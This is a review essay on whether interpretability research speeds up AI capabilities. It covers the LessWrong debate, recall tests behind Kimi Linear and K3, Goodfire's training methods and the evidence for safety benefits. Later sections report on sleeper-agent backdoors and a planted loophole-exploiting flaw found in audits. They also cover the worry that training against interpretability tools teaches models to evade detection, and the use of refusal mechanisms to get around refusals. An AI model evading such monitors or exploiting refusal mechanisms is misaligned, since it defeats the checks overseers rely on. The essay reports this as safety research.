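To distinguish Gao's explanation from plex's, one could check whether people also flock to research that gives equally quick feedback but is of no use to companies. Research on attacking and defending models, together with related work on limiting dangerous abilities, rose from 18% to 60% of safety papers in the data that Silva and Oduro collected. This growth does not settle the matter, because attacks give very quick feedback, since they either work or fail, but companies also want products that withstand them.

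Jozdien, a LessWrong user who had spoken to a fair number of people entering the field, agreed with plex about the possible harm but disagreed about why people chose interpretability. In Jozdien's experience, newcomers chose it because it was easier to understand, offered cleaner projects, and seemed less weird to academics and to people who had not thought much about alignment. Jozdien thought these qualities probably correlated with usefulness for capabilities, but did not see newcomers choosing the field for profit.

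There is some evidence for this. In 2025 Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that five of his eight latest trainees had started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability and were doing very well. Delaney and colleagues noted that academics can do interpretability work on small models and publish the results. Interpretability also fits easily into ordinary science. Only 2% of the interpretability abstracts that Silva and Oduro examined mentioned harm to people, compared with 22% of the abstracts on red-teaming, the practice of attacking models to find their faults.

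If accessibility is the main cause, interpretability should be about as popular where companies do not pay for the research. The MATS cohort is an imperfect test of this. Philanthropic donors funded the programme and half the talks still featured interpretability, but some mentors worked at AI companies and some participants hoped for jobs there. Surveys that asked newcomers for their reasons before they chose a mentor would be better evidence.

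Habryka thought that commercial incentives mattered most in careers. He argued that, of all alignment research, mechanistic interpretability best prepares people for ordinary machine-learning engineering, which pays extremely well. He was confident that a substantial fraction of young alignment researchers chose it partly for that reason. He also thought that companies liked to support junior positions in interpretability because they knew how to judge the work and expected some hires to move into capabilities later.

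Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, accepted the first half of this but mostly doubted the second. He did not believe that anyone at DeepMind hired interpretability researchers hoping they would switch to capabilities, though he found it plausible for junior hiring at Anthropic. Habryka replied that DeepMind would still be less willing to let employees mentor outsiders if the resulting work did not impress machine-learning researchers. Another commenter asked whether Habryka had cause and effect reversed, since people who already enjoy machine-learning engineering might prefer interpretability.

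It would help to answer this if researchers followed trainees for several years and checked whether those who chose interpretability moved into capabilities jobs more often than others who started with similar engineering skills. A higher rate would support Habryka's argument but not plex's, because interpretability could lead people into capabilities jobs even if none of its findings ever improved a model. Greenblatt pointed out that Habryka's argument was different from the post's and had very different implications. The harm would come from what people did after leaving the field, and it would have to be compared with what they would have done otherwise. When MATS asked its winter participants about this, 21% said they would most likely have been working at a technology company on something other than alignment.

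Greenblatt agreed with plex about safety work at AI companies in general. He was sympathetic to the view that commercial incentives drive a high fraction of it and that this fraction does almost nothing to reduce the risk of AI taking over. He said some researchers knowingly choose projects that will go into products, while others drift towards projects that get more support because they are commercially useful. But he doubted that interpretability got much more money because companies saw it as a good commercial bet. He guessed that direct commercial value accounted for less than half of the funding for staff whose stated purpose was to prevent an AI takeover, based on his personal experience and what such teams tend to work on.

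He suggested that companies also support safety teams for the sake of public relations, recruitment and regulation. Pace had similarly suggested, in what he called a more cynical vein, that safety research might be a worthwhile way to attract talent and look responsible. Delaney and colleagues considered the same motives for interpretability. They thought technically skilled applicants would notice the research but customers hardly would. In their view, understanding its models could help a company comply with rules requiring AI decisions to be explainable, but it might also bring those rules sooner by making them practical. They also expected interpretability to make models easier to improve, but the example they cited was the Hyena paper, so their judgement adds little to plex's evidence.

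Publication is weak evidence for choosing between Greenblatt's explanation and plex's. A company that wants a good reputation has to publish, while one that wants an advantage over its rivals should keep its best findings secret. The companies did publish a good deal of interpretability research, but they published even more on human feedback, which had obvious commercial value. Internal budgets would be more informative, especially if a company had kept funding a well-known interpretability team after concluding that the team's work would not improve products.

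### Looking under the streetlight

Effort could be badly distributed even if plex is wrong about the reason. Gao compared the field to someone searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, an argument he said he often made himself. Researchers work on interpretability because they can see what they are doing, while the most important problems may be harder to see. He objected only that a hidden commercial influence isn't needed to explain this.

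Another commenter agreed and said that people who propose ways to align AI often outline a complicated scheme, mention that it will work much better with great interpretability tools, and return to the scheme. Because better tools would help with so many plans, the commenter suspected that few people asked whether anyone could follow all the thoughts of a superintelligent AI. The commenter wanted some interpretability researchers to spend more of their time on the whole alignment problem.

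The streetlight comparison assumes that interpretability is the wrong place to look. If better interpretability tools would improve many plans, that is also a good reason to build them. A year of steady progress may also be worth more than a year spent on a problem nobody knows how to approach. The comparison is more convincing as a warning that people can crowd into a field for reasons unrelated to its importance.

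Gao's explanation also leads to different advice. plex told researchers to form their views away from commercial influence, but Gao's explanation implies that independent researchers would also be drawn to work in which they can make progress, as the donor-funded MATS cohort was. More people would take on the neglected research directions, which Gao described as "utterly soul grinding to work on," only if somebody supported them through long periods with few results.

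A few commenters defended the obedience techniques that plex had grouped with interpretability. One said that getting an AI to do what people want is very nearly the original alignment problem. Another called ChatGPT's good behaviour a low-quality pseudo-alignment that left dangerous abilities in place and made some of them easier to reach, but thought it might still be enough. If an AI that is roughly willing to accept correction tends to stay that way, people could switch it off, repair its faults and even ask it to help. plex believed in a sharp left turn, which implies that this willingness would disappear just when it mattered, and nobody in the thread settled the disagreement.

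plex gave ground on why interpretability is popular. In reply to Gao, plex suggested that company leaders might often favour interpretability because it resembles the machine learning they know, and not because they expect to profit from it. Gao agreed that they liked it far more than "weird philosophy", but added that they liked training on human feedback far more still. plex then told Jozdien that the appeal to newcomers was a large part of what was going on, and that it might well be the main cause, along with the career incentives that Habryka had described. The post had left these out, plex explained, in order to make one point concisely.

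In a later review of the post, plex described its main claim as being that interpretability is not enough to save the world and has strong potential to boost capabilities, and mostly stood by that claim. This version leaves out the post's explanation of why the field became popular.

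## Interpretability in model building and safety checks, 2025–2026

In April 2025, six months after plex's post, Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* described a race between interpretability and AI models' growing abilities. Amodei thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, while a reliable way to diagnose problems inside advanced models could take five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he urged other companies to put more into the work. He also gave them a commercial reason, saying that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations of decisions, and that competitors who disliked the idea should invest more themselves.

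plex had called the commercial incentives obvious, and a person who decides what a company funds had now named one. But Amodei was describing a different product from the one plex feared. His example was mortgage lending, where the law requires explainable decisions and so keeps opaque models out. A lender in that position needs an explanation, not a stronger model. The essay comes closest to plex's concern when it lists what a full "brain scan" of a model should find. The list includes the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses, which would interest anyone trying to improve it. Amodei was also trying to goad rivals into spending, so the passage shows little about how much of Anthropic's own interpretability budget depended on expected sales.

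Neel Nanda moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work he could judge by its practical use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey by Fazl Barez and colleagues, calls the two approaches "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability. Pragmatic researchers look for ways to intervene in a model without first understanding all of its mechanisms. They can notice failure sooner because they can test whether a method beats the alternatives at some task. The change may also bring the field closer to product development, where engineers judge methods in much the same way.

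plex's review of the post, written about a year after publication, offers no new example of a capability gain, so Hyena remained plex's only evidence that interpretability had contributed to a better model design.

### From recall tests to Kimi K3

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models on the same data and found that Hyena, H3 and similar designs still predicted text less well than a strong transformer. The team included Michael Poli, who had led the work on Hyena. To find the kind of text that caused the difference, they separated out tokens that completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text, excluding pairs so common in training that a model could have memorised them. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better, for models of about 360 million parameters.

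| Model | All text | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model twenty times its size.

This was surprising because H3 and Hyena had passed the older recall tests almost perfectly. Those tests asked one question, always at the end, with a small vocabulary. Real text requires many recalls at unpredictable places. Arora and colleagues therefore designed multi-query associative recall, or MQAR. Given

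`A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?`

the model must answer `4, 6, 1, 2, 3`. H3 and Hyena blend tokens using filters that stay the same whatever the text contains, so they struggle when the distance between a symbol and its repetition keeps changing. Attention makes its comparisons afresh for each text. In two-layer models, attention solved MQAR at every length tested, up to 512 tokens, with an internal width of 64. The other designs needed a width at least equal to the length of the text to get above 90%.

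The result supports Leo Gao's distrust of papers that introduce a substitute for attention. It also complicates his claim that interpretability had made no major contribution, because the test that exposed Hyena's weakness drew partly on interpretability research. Arora and colleagues say that they built on mechanistic interpretability, and that designers had adopted recall tests because earlier work linked recall to in-context learning. Interpretability seems to have given designers a new reason to use recall tests, but the tests themselves were older. Arora and colleagues trace research on associative recall back to 1969, and other researchers evaluated neural networks on very similar tests in 2014 and 2016.

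The test then reached a commercial laboratory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, presented a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that replaced most of its attention layers with a cheaper kind called Kimi Delta Attention. Such a layer keeps a memory S of fixed size, which stores values v under keys k. With each new token it updates the memory as

Sₜ = (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

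In the first term, Diag(α) first fades the old contents, then the bracket partly erases whatever the memory holds under the new key. The last term writes in the new value. The number β sets how strongly the layer erases and writes. The new layer learns a separate fading rate for each feature, whereas an earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, used one rate for a whole memory.

The team began its experiments with three small tests, one of which was MQAR. *Kimi Linear* cites *Zoology* for the claim that MQAR results correlate closely with performance on language. The new layer had the highest accuracy of the designs compared as texts grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and it learned MQAR much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba2, a well-known competitor, failed all three tests in this set-up.

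The team then trained large models, which provided much stronger evidence. The full model had 48 billion parameters, used 3 billion of them for each token, and had one layer of full attention for every three of the new kind. After identical training on 1.4 trillion tokens, it scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 47.2 for a model with full attention throughout. It also needed up to 75% less memory to store earlier text and generated text up to six times faster when the input was a million tokens long.

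In July 2026, Moonshot scaled the design up to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, which its model team presented as built on Kimi Delta Attention and a change to how information passes between layers (Kimi, 2026). The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear and counts Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, keeps all 69. GLM-5.3-Flash also uses Kimi Delta Attention.

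Published work thus links interpretability research, through recall tests, to models in commercial use. When Lawrence Chan reviewed the record in 2023, he knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had reached commercial models. But this link does not establish that the models would have come later or been worse without interpretability. *Kimi Linear* describes its layer as a refinement of linear attention and the delta rule, an older method for correcting a memory. The small tests confirmed that the refinement worked, and the large training runs would probably have shown the same thing at greater expense. Interpretability's contribution may have been to save some time and give developers a better idea of what to measure, but nobody has estimated how much it helped.

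Designers still use these tests. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) includes MQAR among its experiments, and *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) combines it with a long-range test named after induction heads. In October, *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) described two established ways of using linear attention in frontier models. Developers mix it either with a few full attention layers or with layers that look back only over a limited window. If the tests have steered several teams away from designs that would have failed, their total effect could be larger than any one report shows, but there is no record of the designs that nobody trained.

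plex had emphasised another route, in which researchers look inside a finished model and find ability that it isn't using. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, survey research that comes close to this. Several of the studies they cover suggest that models already have some ability to reason before the training that is supposed to teach it, and that this training mostly teaches them when to use it. In one study, researchers got a model to reason by adding a small adapter, a set of extra parameters that was tiny compared with the model, and then identified interpretable features inside the adapter.

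That is close to what plex meant by unhobbling. But developers had already built reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, before most of the explanations appeared. Hu and colleagues also use "mechanistic" broadly, including for studies of the text that models write, and they say the field still needs applied interpretability. None of this is yet a clear gain that developers would have missed without interpretability, although companies would benefit from better understanding which training adds ability and which only brings out ability a model already has.

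### Goodfire and intentional design

In February 2026 Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability, announced a $150 million funding round. Investors evidently expected interpretability to make money, but an investment made in 2026 cannot explain why the field was already popular in 2024. At about the same time, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out a plan in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* to use interpretability during training.

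Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards and try again. McGrath wants to see what a model is about to learn from each training example and choose which of those things it learns. He illustrates this with texts in which someone solves arithmetic problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate.

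To separate the two lessons, Goodfire starts from the gradient, which indicates how changes in the model's internal activity would change its error. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into features, supplies a direction fᵢ for each feature. If aᵢₜ is the strength of feature i at token t and gₜ is the gradient there, the feature's score is

scoreᵢ = average over t of aᵢₜ (fᵢ · gₜ)

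A large score means that the example is strongly related to that feature. The developer then uses automatically written labels to identify the features related to pirates. McGrath writes that simply deleting those features' directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way. He says other algorithms can make the selection, but so far only for fairly simple behaviour.

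Marius Hobbhahn and Chan had suggested something similar in 2023, that interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development by letting engineers check what a model had learned. McGrath hopes that the method will let models learn from fewer examples and expects a "dramatically better return to scale". He also hopes that it will prevent models from learning harmful lessons that nobody noticed in the data. The same control would serve both purposes, so Goodfire probably could not develop one without the other.

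Its first large demonstration, *Features as Rewards*, aimed to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise hallucinations, and attached it to a frozen copy of the model. As the model being trained wrote answers, the probe's readings from the frozen copy supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The model being trained could therefore change those readings only by changing the text it wrote, not by rearranging its own internal activity. Goodfire reports that the method worked well at removing hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens of training. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model, which surprised the researchers.

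Reducing hallucinations improves both safety and capability. Doctors and lawyers who rely on a model are safer if it invents less, and they will also pay more for it. Even a model that learned nothing new and only declined to answer when unsure could take on work that nobody would have trusted it with before. The improvement has much less to do with deception, because a model that knows the truth and hides it has a different fault from one that guesses. The experiment is therefore better evidence for plex's view that commercial and safety work overlap than for the hope that interpretability will prevent a catastrophe. McGrath's essay does not compare the method with ordinary ways of reducing hallucinations, so it does not establish whether interpretability made a counterfactual difference. He admits that other methods might work for the pirate example.

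Critics also worried that training a model against an interpretability tool may teach the model to evade detection, which would make the tool unreliable as a safety check. McGrath proposes training with tools that need little compute and reserving different, more thorough ones for testing, but says this solution is still hypothetical.

On LessWrong, people disagreed about how much of Goodfire's business depended on training models this way. One participant read the essay as describing a research direction that might become important, and said that none of the customer work they had seen involved it. Another replied that Goodfire marketed it as a core part of its product, and that people who had worked with the company considered it crucial to sales. The first participant then reported that McGrath had confirmed their account. McGrath is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in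 reassuring people who worry about safety. Both accounts could be true if customers were mainly buying other services while investors were paying for the larger ambition. In the essay, McGrath denies that Goodfire is trying to build superintelligence through self-improving AI. The company's other main aim is to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models, such as models of proteins or disease. But McGrath also wants its training methods to be relevant to the most advanced models, and other companies could use them there whatever Goodfire intends.

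### Evidence of safety benefits

The safety benefits are as hard to isolate as the capability gains. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, but he credits interpretability tools in only some of those investigations. The exercise therefore shows that the tools can help an audit, but not that the auditors needed them.

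Research on "sleeper agents", models with harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger, is better evidence that interpretability contributes something other methods would not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that standard behavioural tests missed the behaviour, but that researchers detected it in 2024 from the models' internal activity. People had hoped interpretability would help with this kind of failure. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might look different inside.

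By 2026 researchers were also giving interpretability tools to auditing agents, AI systems that choose their own tests as they investigate another model. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools gave such agents no clear gain. The tools included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On this evidence, agents could audit a model about as well without the tools, by asking it questions and studying its answers. The finding also matters for Goodfire's plan, because McGrath suggested reserving activation oracles and interpretability agents for the final test of a model. He said that most of his optimism rested on how strong he expected the agents to become.

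The survey also found that steering vectors, which can make a model more honest or less eager to agree with the user when added to its internal activity, often work less well on tasks related to the examples they worked on. They can also fail without warning. An analyst who finds no sign of deception may have examined only a fraction of the model's computations and might wrongly declare it safe. Barez and colleagues still think looking inside models will remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, and they recommend using it alongside those tests.

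The survey lists four kinds of risk from mechanistic interpretability: false confidence, tools that fail in deployment, malicious use, and resources taken from other safety work. It does not list faster progress in capabilities. It calls the techniques "inherently dual-use", by which it means that an attacker who learns how a model refuses dangerous requests could write requests that avoid the refusal. Plex's concern was that companies could use the findings to build stronger models. Because the survey is about safety applications, the omission is weak evidence that the capability risk is small. It does suggest that the risk was not a leading concern for the group that wrote the survey, which included academics and people from AI companies. They advised researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when publishing them could do too much harm. But they opposed restricting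 interpretability research itself, arguing that openness lets outsiders check results and find failures.

The fourth risk Barez and colleagues describe resembles plex and Gao's shared complaint from 2024 that interpretability might be getting too much of the field's effort. Training one kind of interpretability tool on a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU hours, and the largest models are hundreds of times bigger. Barez and colleagues advise funders to estimate how much safety a large investment in interpretability would add compared with other uses of the money.

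New model designs may also be harder to interpret. Researchers developed most of today's interpretability methods for transformers. According to the survey, models with a running memory raise questions that earlier work did not address, such as how the memory stores and updates information. Kimi K3 has this kind of memory in about three-quarters of its layers. To the extent that interpretability research helped people design such models, it helped produce systems that current interpretability methods fit less well.
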